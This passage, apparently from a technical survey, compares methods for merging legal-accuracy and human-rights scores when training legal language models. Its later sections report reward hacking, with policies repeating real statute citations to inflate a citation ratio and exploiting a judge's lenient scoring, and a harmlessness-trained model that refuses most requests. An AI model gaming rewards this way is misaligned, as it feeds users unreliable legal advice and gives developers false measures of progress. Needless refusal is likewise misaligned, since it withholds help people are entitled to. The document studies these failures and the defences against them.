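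The framework allows several floors, each with its own multiplier, so a developer could set a floor for each right. This would stop good scores on freedom of expression from offsetting bad ones on fair trials, but it still wouldn't protect individual users.

A better approach is to limit how often answers fail. The developer could require that no more than 1% of answers score below 0.50 on rights. In the example, the best policy would then give A at most 1% of the time and C otherwise. This still uses constrained training, but applies the constraint to something closer to what users experience.

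### Choosing the weights

Floors rule out unacceptable answers, but the developer still needs weights to rank the rest. Legal experts can help set those weights by comparing answers whose scores the developer already knows. Suppose they judge an answer with 0.80 for accuracy and 0.60 for rights to be as good as one with 0.70 for accuracy and 0.75 for rights. They then treat 0.10 of accuracy as worth 0.15 of rights, which implies a weight of 0.6 on accuracy and 0.4 on rights.

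The comparisons can also show that a weighted sum is the wrong formula. If the experts prefer C to both A and B, no set of weights can reproduce their judgement.

A score's influence on the ranking also depends on how much it varies, not only on its weight. If a policy's answers range from 0.70 to 0.90 on accuracy and from 0.10 to 0.90 on rights, equal weights give rights about four times as much influence. A developer can correct for this by rescaling both scores to the same spread before applying the weights. The spread will change as the policy improves, so the developer should check it again during training.

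With dozens of rubric items, asking experts about every weight becomes impractical. A separate team, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, set the weights automatically from the entropy of each item's ratings. The entropy here measures how widely an item's ratings vary across answers, so it differs from the entropy that He and colleagues used to measure disagreement between judges. An item k with entropy Hₖ gets the weight:

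wₖ = exp(−Hₖ/τ) / Σ exp(−Hⱼ/τ)

The sum covers all the items, and τ, normally 2, controls how strongly the formula penalises high entropy. With τ = 2, two items with entropies of 1 and 2 get weights of about 0.62 and 0.38.

ENCORE is based on a pattern in a large language model's ratings of about 70,000 pairs of responses on ten safety rules. Rules with more varied ratings were less accurate predictors of which response people preferred, with a correlation of −0.93. On the safety part of RewardBench, a test of reward models, ENCORE chose the right response 88.5% of the time, compared with 85.5% for equal weights and 86.0% for weights learned by a small neural network. Most of the gain over equal weights came from one of the five tasks, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. With a different underlying model, ENCORE scored 83.1% and equal weights 77.7%.

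Low entropy is a poor definition of reliability, however. A rule that passes every answer has zero entropy and would get the highest weight, though it can't distinguish between answers. A rule that passes half the answers and is always right has the highest entropy possible for a pass-or-fail rule. The pattern may hold for general safety rules but not for law. In a rights rubric, nearly every answer might pass an item on torture, while answers vary widely on freedom of assembly. ENCORE would then give less weight to assembly, even though the policy may need the most training there. A developer should check the pattern against expert labels before relying on it.

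*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem, that overlapping rubric items count the same thing more than once. Its method, Recursive Rubric Decomposition, starts with a rubric written by a language model. If more than two of the eight sample answers satisfy an item, the method splits it into narrower ones. It then removes items that are redundant or seem to point in the wrong direction, and stops once it has rejected enough proposed items to suggest that few useful ones remain.

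The weights come from a limit on how often the rubric picks the wrong answer:

probability of error ≤ exp(−½ × (w·μ)² / (wᵀVw))

w is the list of weights, and μ measures how well each item separates better answers from worse ones. V is the covariance matrix of the items' errors, which measures how much each item's errors vary and how much different items' errors vary together. Two items with the same errors increase the denominator, so they are less useful than two independent items.

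Calculating the best weights would require μ, and therefore labels showing which answers are better. Shen and colleagues avoid this by whitening, which sets the weights to V^(−1/2) multiplied by a vector of ones. They estimate V from unlabelled answers.

Suppose a rubric for the protest question has three items: whether the answer mentions the right of assembly, whether it mentions constitutional protection for protests, and whether it cites the ordinance. The items vary equally, the two rights items have a correlation of 0.8, and the third is independent. Equal weights would give the rights items 67% of the total. Whitening gives them relative weights of 0.75 each, against 1 for the third item, which reduces their share to 60%. Even if the two rights items were almost identical, their share would fall only to about 59%, so it's important to remove duplicates first.

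The results suggest that writing better rubric items matters more than weighting them. On 350 difficult pairs of answers, GPT-4o picked the better answer 55.6% of the time without a rubric and only 42.9% with a simple rubric that a language model had written from the question alone. Recursive Rubric Decomposition raised accuracy to 70.0% with equal weights, 72.4% with weights chosen by a language model, and 73.3% with whitening. The difference between the last two is about three pairs. Whitening also led by around one point in the other three comparisons, including two on a set of about 10,000 human preferences, so its advantage is probably real but small.

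One of the method's filters could be risky for rights. It discards items that favour a weaker model's answers over a stronger model's, on the assumption that the stronger model's answers are better. But a model can be stronger in general and still be worse at respecting rights, so the filter might remove the items that reveal this. For rights items, a developer should instead use answers that human rights experts have labelled.

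Whitening also can't determine how much weight legal accuracy should have relative to rights. If the rubric has only one score for each and both vary equally, whitening gives them equal weights however closely they overlap. It can stop ten similar items on assembly from outweighing one item on the ordinance, but the developer still has to choose and justify the balance between law and rights.

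## Should the criteria be merged in the labels, in the reward model or during training?

A developer can merge the legal accuracy and rights-based criteria when annotators label answers, when the reward model learns from the labels, or when the policy trains on the scores. Merging late is usually better, because the developer can see which criterion an answer failed and change the balance without starting again. No published study appears to compare the three stages for these criteria, so the evidence comes from one merger of legal reward models and from training on other criteria, such as helpfulness and harmlessness.

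### One label or two

An annotator who picks one overall winner merges the criteria at the earliest stage, and the label doesn't record why that answer won. In the protest example, answer A scores 0.95 for accuracy and 0.20 for rights, B scores the reverse, and C scores 0.55 on both, so in every pair one answer is better on accuracy and the other is better on rights.

Pairs in which the two criteria don't conflict provide no evidence about how to balance them. A correct answer that explains the right of assembly beats an incorrect answer that omits it, whatever the weights. If 95% of a set of 2,000 pairs are like this, the other 100 determine how the reward model trades accuracy against rights. The habits of a few annotators could then determine that balance without anyone noticing.

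The alternative is to collect a separate label for each criterion. The PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, for example, has about 83,400 entries, each with two responses to the same question. Annotators recorded separately which response was more helpful and which was more harmless, and each entry also has labels for the safety of the responses. In *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the dataset to train a model to be both helpful and harmless. Safe RLHF uses this kind of data to train one model of helpfulness and another of harm.

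A label for each response on its own is useful for setting a floor. Bradley-Terry scores are only relative, so zero doesn't mark the line between acceptable and unacceptable answers. A developer can put the line at zero by having experts mark each answer as a pass or a fail on rights, then adding this penalty to the reward model's training loss:

−log σ(s × R(x, y)), where s is 1 for a pass and −1 for a fail

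The loss for a passing answer is about 0.31 if its score is 1 and about 1.31 if its score is −1, so training pushes the scores of passing answers above zero and those of failing answers below it.

Labelling accuracy and rights separately takes about twice as many judgements, but the developer can give each judgement to an expert in that criterion. Separate labels are also easier to update. When a new statute changes the correct answer to a question about strikes, lawyers have to recheck the accuracy labels, but many of the rights labels can stay.

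It's less clear whether lawyers would also agree with each other more often if they judged accuracy and rights separately. A developer could test this with 200 pairs of answers. One group of lawyers would pick an overall winner for each pair, and a second would judge the two criteria separately. The developer would then compare the agreement within each group.

Standard DPO forces a merger at this stage because it needs one winner per pair. The simplest rule is to keep only the pairs in which one answer is at least as good on both criteria and better on at least one. This rule would discard every pair from the protest example. But if a lawyer wrote a fourth answer that stated the permit rule correctly and explained the right of assembly, it should match or beat the other three on both criteria, which would give the developer three usable pairs. The policy could then learn what a good answer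 looks like without anyone deciding how to weight the two criteria. The rule doesn't help when every available answer to a question has a serious fault.

### Merging trained reward models

A developer who has separate labels can train a reward model for each criterion and merge the models afterwards. Cai and colleagues tried this with their three legal reward models for Style, Element and Chain. All three started from the same base model, so it was possible to calculate how far training had moved each weight inside the network. They added all three sets of changes to the base model:

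merged weights = base weights + Style changes + Element changes + Chain changes

There was good reason to expect this to work, because the three models' sets of changes barely overlapped. The cosine similarity between two sets of changes is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. Between these models, its absolute value averaged at most 0.03 and never exceeded 0.14.

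The results were uneven all the same. The table shows how well each model selected answers, compared with choosing at random.

| Dimension | Random choice | Specialist model | Merged model | Share of the improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 50.00 | 81.75 | 69.75 | 62% |
| Element | 49.63 | 66.32 | 65.77 | 97% |
| Chain | 45.41 | 50.46 | 46.84 | 28% |

The Element score, which covers the parties, facts, statutes and decision, barely fell. The Chain score, which covers the quality of the reasoning, lost most of its advantage and fell below the 47.80 that the original rubric reached without any training.

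Weight changes that don't overlap can still affect each other because a neural network multiplies its weights together. For example, if a model's output is the product of two weights that both start at 1, raising either weight to 2 adds 1 to the output, but raising both adds 3 instead of 2. The two changes are perpendicular, so their cosine similarity is 0. Large networks contain many such interactions, and low cosine similarity doesn't rule them out.

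Part of the loss may also come from testing a combined score on a single criterion. If the merged model gives each answer one score, as the method suggests, that score will depend on the statutes and the reasoning as well as the style. Even a perfect merger would then score lower than the Style model on a test of style alone.

This experiment is a reason to be careful with merging weights, but Cai and colleagues didn't test other ways of merging. They added all three sets of changes at full strength, and scaling one down might have preserved more of the others. They also didn't compare the merged model with one trained on all three kinds of label together, or use the merged model to train a policy. A developer with only two criteria could avoid the problem by running two reward models, though this would take more computing time.

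### Training one model on both criteria

A single reward model can also learn several scores at once. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, trained a language model with two small output layers, called heads. The first head gives an answer one overall score and learns from preference pairs. The second gives a score for each of several attributes, such as helpfulness and correctness, and learns from numerical ratings. The training loss adds the errors of the two heads:

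loss = −log σ(R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻)) + Σ (predicted rating − actual rating)²

Each part is an average over its own dataset. Both heads use the same internal representation of an answer, so training on one kind of label can improve the other head's scores.

Joint training helped in most of the tests. On RewardBench, with a seven-billion-parameter model and 40,000 preference pairs, it raised the attribute head's accuracy from 66.0% to 79.9%. With a two-billion-parameter model, it raised the overall head's accuracy from 64.2% to 71.0%. Training two separate models and averaging their scores was less reliable. In one test, which used the scores to pick the best of many answers, averaging in the weaker attribute model gave worse results than using the overall model alone.

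The two datasets don't have to contain the same questions or answers. That would be useful here, because few answers are likely to have expert labels for both legal accuracy and rights. A developer could train the first head on lawyers' preferences and the second on separate ratings for accuracy and rights, counting the error only for the ratings that exist. However, Zhang and colleagues didn't test training with missing ratings, and they used no legal data.

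They also prove that a high overall score guarantees a certain average score on the attributes. The proof assumes that attribute ratings tend to rise with overall preference, which is reasonable for helpfulness and correctness but could fail if annotators like comforting mistakes about their rights. The guarantee also covers only the average, which can hide a bad failure on one criterion. Using the second head's separate scores for law and rights would be safer than relying on the overall score to reflect them.

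*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (FARO; Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) merges two criteria more tightly. FARO fits a Bradley-Terry model to preference pairs while limiting differences between demographic groups. In one version, the average probability that the model gives to the annotators' preferred answer must be nearly the same for every group. If it is 0.80 for one group and 0.65 for another, the gap is 0.15. A Lagrange multiplier raises the penalty for as long as the gap exceeds the permitted limit, much as in Safe RLHF. But FARO applies the penalty while training the reward model, before the reward is used to train the policy.

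Choi and colleagues tested three small models on BBQ, a benchmark that checks whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question doesn't give enough information to answer it. This version of FARO reduced Gemma-2-2B's bias score on such questions from 14.73 to 6.81, while its accuracy on them fell from 63.9% to 63.2%. The bias scores of the other two models fell by about a fifth. Choi and colleagues compared these results with the original language models, so ordinary preference training may account for part of the improvement. The test also only required the reward model to choose between existing answers, which is easier than teaching a policy to write fair ones.

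The FARO paper proves that, under the same training settings, a policy trained on a FARO reward will be at least as fair as one trained on an ordinary reward, apart from a small margin of error. It doesn't prove that the policy will be fairer.

A reward model that makes the same mistakes about everyone's right to a fair trial would still satisfy FARO's constraint. A developer could try a constraint on rights instead, such as a limit of 1% on the share of pairs in which the reward model ranks an answer that violates a right above one that respects it, though whether this works is an open question. The reward model would still output a single score with the limit built in, so the developer would have to retrain it to change the limit.

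### What GRPO loses by adding the scores first

If the reward model outputs separate scores, the developer can wait until policy training to combine them. The usual method is to add the scores and use GRPO to compare the totals within each group of answers, but this can discard information.

Suppose an answer gets one point for passing on accuracy and one for passing on rights, and the policy writes two answers to each of two questions:

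- For the first question, one answer fails both criteria and the other passes only on accuracy, so the totals are 0 and 1.
- For the second question, one answer fails both criteria and the other passes both, so the totals are 0 and 2.

GRPO rescales the total rewards within each group, so the advantages are −1 and 1 for both questions. Training therefore reinforces an accurate answer that ignores rights as strongly as one that meets both criteria.

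Shih-Yang Liu and colleagues proposed a variant called GDPO in 2026 to fix this. According to *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026), GDPO calculates a separate advantage for each criterion within the group, adds the advantages, and then rescales the sums across the whole batch of questions. For the first question, the rights scores are identical and contribute nothing, so the sums are −1 and 1. For the second, both criteria contribute and the sums are −2 and 2. Rescaling over the two questions gives about ±0.63 and ±1.26, so the better answer to the second question, which passes both tests, is reinforced twice as strongly as the better answer to the first.

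GDPO also changes the balance between the criteria. Suppose two of four answers pass only on accuracy, one passes only on rights, and one fails both. GRPO gives the first three the same advantage, 0.58. GDPO gives 0.42 to each accurate answer and 0.73 to the answer that passes on rights, because passing on rights is rarer in this group. This may be useful if the policy neglects rights. But the rare pass could also come from an answer like B, which calls a valid ordinance void, and GDPO would then reward that legally wrong answer more than the accurate ones.

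GDPO is harder to use with floors because it scales each criterion separately before combining them. One solution is to check the floors before scaling. If an answer misses either floor, the developer replaces both of its scores with the negative of its total shortfall. Any answer that passes both floors then scores higher on both criteria than any answer that doesn't, and separate scaling can't reverse that order.

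The evidence that GDPO improves results is mixed. He and colleagues trained models to use software tools, with one reward for the right format and another for correct tool calls. The smaller model was more accurate with GDPO than with GRPO (33.8% against 32.6%), but the larger model was less accurate (35.6% against 36.3%). On a summarising task, GDPO scored 18.8 out of 20 and GRPO 18.2.

### Changing the weights as the policy learns

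Policies often learn one criterion faster than another. Once nearly every answer does well on a criterion, the remaining differences may be mostly noise from the judge. GDPO still scales them up until they count as much as real differences on the other criterion.

Take four answers with these scores:

| Answer | Accuracy | Rights | GDPO sum | GDPO sum with SAW weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0 | 1.92 |
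| 2 | 0.97 | 0.20 | 0 | −1.92 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.20 | −2 | −2.00 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 2 | 2.00 |

Answer 1 is much better than answer 2 on rights and only 0.02 worse on accuracy, yet GDPO rates them equally. SAW (Stage-Aware Dynamic Weighting) corrects this by weighting each criterion by its coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of its scores divided by their mean. If these four answers were the whole batch, the coefficient would be about 0.01 for accuracy and 0.50 for rights. Rights would get 98% of the weight, so answer 1 would score far higher than answer 2.

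He and colleagues found that SAW improved overall accuracy on the tool-calling task by 0.1 to 1.0 percentage points, depending on the model and whether they combined it with GRPO or GDPO. Scores on some parts of the test fell slightly. On the summarising task, SAW added 0.6 points out of 20 to GRPO's score and 0.27 to GDPO's. These gains are small, but SAW added less than 3% to the time per training step. A rival method that calculates how each objective would change the model added 159% to 189%.

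The weights in the protest-style example would be dangerous in a system that gives legal advice. With GRPO, they would let a gain of 0.01 on rights offset a fall of almost 0.5 on accuracy. If accuracy started to fall, its scores would spread out and its weight would rise again, but by then the policy would already be giving worse advice. SAW lets the developer multiply its weights by fixed priorities, which would reduce the problem, and a floor on accuracy would limit the damage further.

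SAW also fits poorly with Bradley-Terry scores. Adding 100 to every accuracy score should make no difference, but it raises the mean so much that the coefficient of variation falls almost to zero and accuracy loses nearly all its weight. He and colleagues acknowledge that adding a constant affects the weights. They suggest subtracting the lowest score in the batch when a learned reward model has no known minimum, but they didn't test this. They tested SAW with only two rewards at a time, which would cover one score each for law and rights but not a separate score for every right.

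### When one criterion improves and the other gets worse

A composite score can rise throughout training while one of its parts falls. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, trained small models to solve maths problems, with separate rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. They compared their own method of combining the rewards with nine existing ones. They counted a run as interference if one objective fell clearly from its peak while another improved. This happened in 19 of 30 runs on three models, and the objective that fell was always accuracy.

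Unstable training doesn't fully explain the drop. One model finished at 53.5% accuracy when Lu and Jiang trained it for accuracy alone, but at 35.9% when they used a weighted sum of all three rewards. When they rewarded another model for writing computer programs that were both correct and short, the programs shrank from 73 tokens to 19, and the share that passed their tests also fell, from 57% to 42%.

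The rights criterion could have the same effect on legal accuracy if it's easier for the policy to satisfy. It's easier to add a sentence about freedom of assembly than to work out whether an ordinance is valid. This is only an analogy to Lu and Jiang's experiments, none of which involved law.

The choice of model mattered more than the choice of method. Of the 19 runs with interference, 18 used one of two models from the Qwen2.5 family. On a newer model, Qwen3-1.7B, eight of the ten methods improved all three objectives. A developer therefore can't assume a method that worked on one model will work on another.

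Lu and Jiang explain part of the pattern by looking at a single small training step, which makes answers with high composite scores slightly more likely. Accuracy rises if those answers also tend to be more accurate:

change in average accuracy ≈ η × Cov(accuracy, composite score)

Here η is the size of the step, and Cov is the covariance across the answers that the policy currently gives, averaged over the questions. If the composite is a weighted sum with weight w on accuracy, the covariance has two parts:

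Cov(accuracy, composite score) = w × Var(accuracy) + (1 − w) × Cov(accuracy, rights)

The first part is never negative. The second is negative if the more accurate answers tend to do worse on rights.

If the policy gives answers A, B and C equally often, the variance of accuracy is 0.094 and its covariance with rights is −0.094. With weights of 0.4 on accuracy and 0.6 on rights, the weighted sum of these two values is about −0.019, so training makes the policy less accurate. If the policy also gives a good answer, scoring 0.95 on both criteria, and a poor one, scoring 0.10 on both, and all five answers are equally likely, the variance is 0.129 and the covariance is 0.017. With the same weights, the sum is about 0.062, so training improves accuracy. It also improves the rights score.

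The two cases use the same weights and differ only in the range of answers the policy can already produce. Before adjusting the weights, a developer should check whether the policy ever writes an answer that is good on both criteria. If it doesn't, supervised training on example answers written by lawyers may help more than a more sophisticated formula for combining the criteria.

The covariance rule describes only one step and does not account for some failures. In the maths runs with a weighted sum, accuracy rose to about 50% and then fell to 36%, although its covariance with the composite was almost never negative. Lu and Jiang suggest that some models also get stuck at solutions that favour the easy objectives, for reasons that depend on the network.

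Their own method, COVER, raises the weight on an objective whenever its covariance drops below a target. On the maths problems, the highest target they tried raised final accuracy from 35.8% to 43.5%, while the conciseness score fell from 0.96 to 0.86. At that setting, COVER kept raising the weight on accuracy until it reached 74% of the total, so some of the gain may come simply from the higher weight. On a summarising task, COVER failed to stop summaries from shrinking from 44 tokens to about 4 and losing most of their content.

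For a legal model, the easiest safeguard is to train one version on accuracy alone and compare it with the version trained on both criteria. The developer should also test the policy on each criterion separately throughout training and save checkpoints, so that it can go back to one from before either score began to fall.

### Balancing the updates

Another option is to keep the scores separate until the policy update. Each criterion has a gradient, the direction of change in the policy's weights that would improve that criterion fastest. The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) looks for a direction that improves every criterion at once.

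Suppose a model had only two weights, and the gradient was (4, 0) for accuracy and (0, 1) for rights. MGDA picks the shortest weighted average of the two gradients, which is about (0.24, 0.94). A small step in this direction improves accuracy and rights by the same amount, even though accuracy could improve much faster.

Li and colleagues (not the team behind the "optimistic" training method) designed GAPO (Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization) to address this. In its simplest version, GAPO first scales each gradient to a length of 1. The two gradients become (1, 0) and (0, 1), the direction becomes (0.5, 0.5), and accuracy improves four times as fast as rights. The scaling also lets the developer multiply all the rights scores by ten without changing the direction, which helps when the scores come from reward models with different scales.

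They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on PKU-SafeRLHF and compared several methods:

| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69% |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 39% |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99% |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68% |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 80% |
| GAPO | 7.48 | 7.92 | 84% |

Training on harmlessness alone produced a model that refused most requests. A legal model trained only on rights-based criteria might similarly refuse to explain any law that restricts rights.

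GAPO had the best balance, but the scores came from the same reward models used to train the policies, so the table partly measures how well each method optimized its training rewards. In a more independent comparison, GPT-4o judged responses to 129 ordinary requests and 83 designed to provoke harmful answers, and it also rated GAPO above Safe RLHF.

Safe RLHF's result shows that a model can meet a floor on average harmlessness and still give many harmful responses. The method aims to keep the average above zero. The starting model already averaged 1.78, and Li and colleagues suspect that the weight on harmlessness therefore dropped quickly. Training left the average almost unchanged, and about a third of the responses were still harmful.

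A developer who uses GAPO still has to choose between law and rights. GAPO stops when no small change would improve both criteria. It can therefore stop at a policy that always gives answer A, because any move towards B or C improves rights but reduces accuracy. The developer would need to set a minimum for rights to rule that policy out.

### The cost of settling on one set of weights

If the developer chooses weights and trains a policy on them, the policy will usually be wrong for any other weights. The formula for the best policy in the first section shows by how much. Write π_w for the best policy under the old weights and π_v for the best policy under the new ones. If the developer keeps π_w after switching to the new weights, the loss is:

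β × KL(π_w ‖ π_v)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the first policy's probabilities differ from the second's. It is zero only when the policies are identical. As before, β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference policy. The loss includes both the composite score and this penalty.

Suppose β is 0.1 and the reference policy gives A, B and C equally often. With a weight of 0.6 on accuracy and 0.4 on rights, the best policy gives A 63% of the time, C 23% and B 14%. If the developer swaps the weights, the best policy gives B 63% of the time and A 14%. The old policy's average composite score under the new weights is 0.53, while a retrained policy would reach 0.61.

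Retraining for every change takes a lot of compute. Li and colleagues tested Rewarded Soups, which uses less compute by training one policy for each criterion and then averaging the two policies' network weights in different proportions. They compared it with two methods that train a new policy for each of four balances between helpfulness and harmlessness. One used a weighted sum of the rewards, and the other was P-GAPO, a version of GAPO that applies the chosen balance to the scaled gradients. Both gave better trade-offs than Rewarded Soups. P-GAPO did better than the weighted sum at 40:60 and 60:40, and slightly worse at 20:80 and 80:20.

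A developer who keeps the scores separate can make small changes to their weights without retraining. The policy writes several answers to each question, and the new weights are used to pick one. This takes more computing time per question and works only if the policy still writes the kind of answer that the new weights favour.

The choice of weights matters less when the policy can write answers that score well on both criteria. If the reference policy in the example also gave an answer that scored 0.95 on both as often as the other three, the best policy would choose it 93% of the time under either set of weights. The loss from using the wrong weights would fall from about 0.073 to 0.005.

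## How can an answer score well without being accurate or respecting rights?

Combining two scores carefully achieves little if they don't measure legal accuracy and respect for rights. The reward model may learn to reward a surface feature, such as length, that happened to go with good answers in its training data. Or it may score most answers correctly, but training teaches the policy to write the kind that the reward model scores too highly.

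An answer that scores well without being accurate or respecting rights is an example of reward hacking, which means raising the reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. A common form is superficial compliance, in which an answer appears to meet a criterion but doesn't. A legal answer might cite many statutes without applying them, or mention a right without telling the user how to rely on it.

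### Learning length instead of law

The response pairs in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* show how a reward model can learn to rely on a surface feature, in this case length. The preferred response attempted an answer when the passages supplied with the question contained one and declined when they didn't. Responses that declined were usually one short sentence, so length was a strong clue. The table gives average lengths in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

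| Do the passages contain the answer? | Preferred response | Rejected response | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Attempts an answer (94 tokens) | Declines (11 tokens) | 610 |
| Yes | Better attempt (77 tokens) | Worse attempt (78 tokens) | 263 |
| No | Declines (12 tokens) | Attempts an answer (104 tokens) | 347 |

If every pair followed these averages, a reward model that ignored the passages and always chose the longer response would be right on about 64% of the pairs in which only one response declined.

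Untrained models often had the opposite bias. On the general benchmark ContextualJudgeBench, Ministral-8B chose the preferred response in 82% of the question-answering pairs that tested conciseness, but only 28% of those that tested completeness. This is partly because a language model's usual score for a response is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, which are negative, so every extra token lowers the total. A refusal of 11 tokens averaging −1.0 scores −11, while an answer of 94 tokens averaging −0.5 scores −47. The refusal scores higher even though the answer's tokens are more probable on average, and dividing each score by the response's length would reverse the result.

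The researchers tested models on the legal pairs with the length-adjusted score. They also had Ministral-8B rewrite the short responses to be closer in length to the others. Training on the original legal pairs raised the model's accuracy by 2.6 points, while training on the same number of rewritten pairs raised it by 22.5 points, to 81.8%.

This probably overstates the benefit of removing the length clue, because the researchers rewrote the test pairs in the same way. The rewriting also changed more than length. Where the passages contained the answer, it replaced the short refusal with a confident answer written without the passages. Refusals then appeared only as preferred responses in these pairs, so always preferring a refusal became a new shortcut.

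The final model doesn't seem to have relied on that shortcut everywhere. On ContextualJudgeBench, a version trained on both general and rewritten legal pairs still preferred an answer to a needless refusal 93% of the time. But it was still biased towards short responses. In a manual review of 40 of its remaining mistakes, it had preferred a shorter, less complete response in 55% of them.

Rights data could contain similar clues. If human rights lawyers write the good answers and a small language model writes the bad ones, the reward model could learn to recognise lawyers' prose instead of respect for rights.

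### Finding the answers that a judge overrates

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, is the best-known account of the second problem. Sahoo and Shenk (2026) summarise its main result in *Better Call Reward*. As training moves a policy further from its starting point, the true quality of its answers rises, peaks and then falls, while the reward model's scores keep rising.

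A test on a fixed set of answers can miss this problem. Suppose a judge model overrates one answer in 100, so it looks 99% reliable. If GRPO samples groups of eight answers, about 8% of the groups will contain at least one overrated answer. Where that answer gets the highest score, training makes answers like it more likely. Once they make up 10% of the policy's output, 57% of groups will contain at least one. The judge's error rate on the policy's answers is then ten times higher, even though the judge hasn't changed.

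Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They used GRPO to train a seven-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. One judge model supplied the reward, and a panel of three stronger models checked its verdicts. Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated what share of the rubric items that the training judge had just started to credit, weighted by importance, were rejected by all three panel members.

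| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with the panel before training | Newly credited items that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 83% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 76% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92% | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92% | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

Some newly credited items would be wrong even without reward hacking, because a judge's random errors vary between checks. The rise under GPT-4o-mini is therefore better evidence of hacking than the level. In medicine, 14-billion- and 32-billion-parameter policies showed a similar rise of about 25 points, so the problem wasn't limited to a small policy. The panel can also be wrong, although its unanimous rejections matched human experts' verdicts fairly well on a separate sample (F1 of about 0.80).

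On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the score of the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini rose and then fell, as Gao and his co-authors described. It improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then dropped to 0.277 by step 450, even though the policy's training reward was still rising. The policy trained with the stronger judge reached 0.319 and stayed close to that.

The judges' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. A legal rubric could invite all three. Suppose an item for the protest question requires an answer to say that the permit rule applies and explain how the right of assembly limits it:

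- The judge might give full credit to an answer that only says the rule applies. Partial answers like this made up 36% of the mistakes.
- It might treat "protests matter in a democracy" as an explanation of the right, although the answer never gives one. Reading in missing content made up 35%.
- It might accept a paragraph about free speech because the topic is close enough. Loose matching made up 29%.

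The stronger judge made about a seventh as many of these mistakes, but in nearly the same proportions, so a better judge model is likely to reduce superficial compliance without changing its form.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers were under the same policy without the rubric. This gap narrows as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the gap stopped narrowing at about the time the panel's scores peaked, long before the training reward peaked. The gap can't reveal a badly written rubric because it measures progress towards that rubric.

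### Repeating a genuine citation

*Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* reports a clear case of reward hacking on legal text. Its reward for citing real statutes relies on a program that extracts the citations from a model's reasoning and compares each one with a database of Chinese law. A citation counts as genuine if its name and number are right and the text it quotes appears in the statute. The reward is:

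genuine citations / all citations

An answer with no citations scores zero. Every mention counts separately, so an answer can raise its score by repeating a real citation. Suppose an answer about the protest cites the ordinance once and a made-up court ruling once. It scores 1/2. If it cites the ordinance nine times and the made-up ruling once, it scores 9/10, although the user still gets the same false information.

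The researchers started with a version of Qwen3-8B that had already been through supervised legal training. They compared ordinary GRPO, which left the citation reward on throughout, with a method that switched it off when it stopped helping. Both methods also included rewards for the legal tasks themselves.

| | Before reinforcement learning | Citation reward always on | Citation reward switched off |
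|---|---|---|---|
| Citation reward | 0.542 | 0.934 | 0.761 |
| Score for applying the right statutes | 0.667 | 0.669 | 0.681 |
| Citations per answer | 3.18 | 12.46 | 4.27 |
| Mentions of each correct and relevant statute | 1.21 | 4.87 | 1.48 |

Under ordinary GRPO, the citation reward rose by 0.392 while the score for applying the law rose by 0.002. By a rough calculation, repeating genuine citations could explain most of the citation gain. At the start, an average answer had about 1.7 genuine citations and 1.5 faulty ones. Adding only genuine citations until the total reached 12.46 would have raised the genuine share to about 0.88. The rest of the gain suggests that the model also made somewhat fewer faulty citations, so the reward had some benefit.

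A policy could also have earned a perfect ratio by citing only one statute that certainly exists. The task rewards probably discouraged this, because omitting relevant statutes lowers the score for applying the law. Repeating a statute was a better way to raise the total reward because it doesn't affect that score, which counts each statute once.

LABPO (Lifecycle-Aware Backtrackable Policy Optimization), the method that switches rewards off, keeps the main task rewards on and adds one auxiliary reward at a time, for qualities such as format, style or genuine citations. Every 100 steps, it tests the policy on separate questions. If the best result has improved by less than 0.0005 over the last four tests, LABPO switches off the auxiliary reward and restores the best version of the policy from that period. This also removes bad behavior the policy learned after its peak.

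LABPO limited the repetition but didn't eliminate it, since citations per answer still rose by about a third. The improvement in applying the law was small, and the paper gives no margin of error for it.

In a broader test with six auxiliary rewards, the average score across legal tasks was 0.7786 with LABPO, 0.7671 with all six rewards on throughout, and 0.7684 with only the task rewards. Leaving every auxiliary reward on was therefore no better than having none. LABPO can require up to 80% more training steps than ordinary GRPO because it repeats the steps it discards.

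Deciding when to retire a reward also requires a reliable test of whether the policy is still improving. The researchers could check answers about statutes against real court judgments, but a developer would need expert labels on the test questions to assess rights. If the judge that supplies the rights reward also scores the test, superficial compliance will look like progress and the developer will keep using the reward.

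### Sounding like a lawyer without reaching a conclusion

In Sahoo and Shenk's experiment, the reward didn't measure correctness at all. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on yes-or-no questions from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tests. The reward was:

R = 1.0 × citations + 0.7 × legal jargon + 0.3 × length

The three scores measured how many standard deviations a response was above or below the untrained model's average, capped at three.

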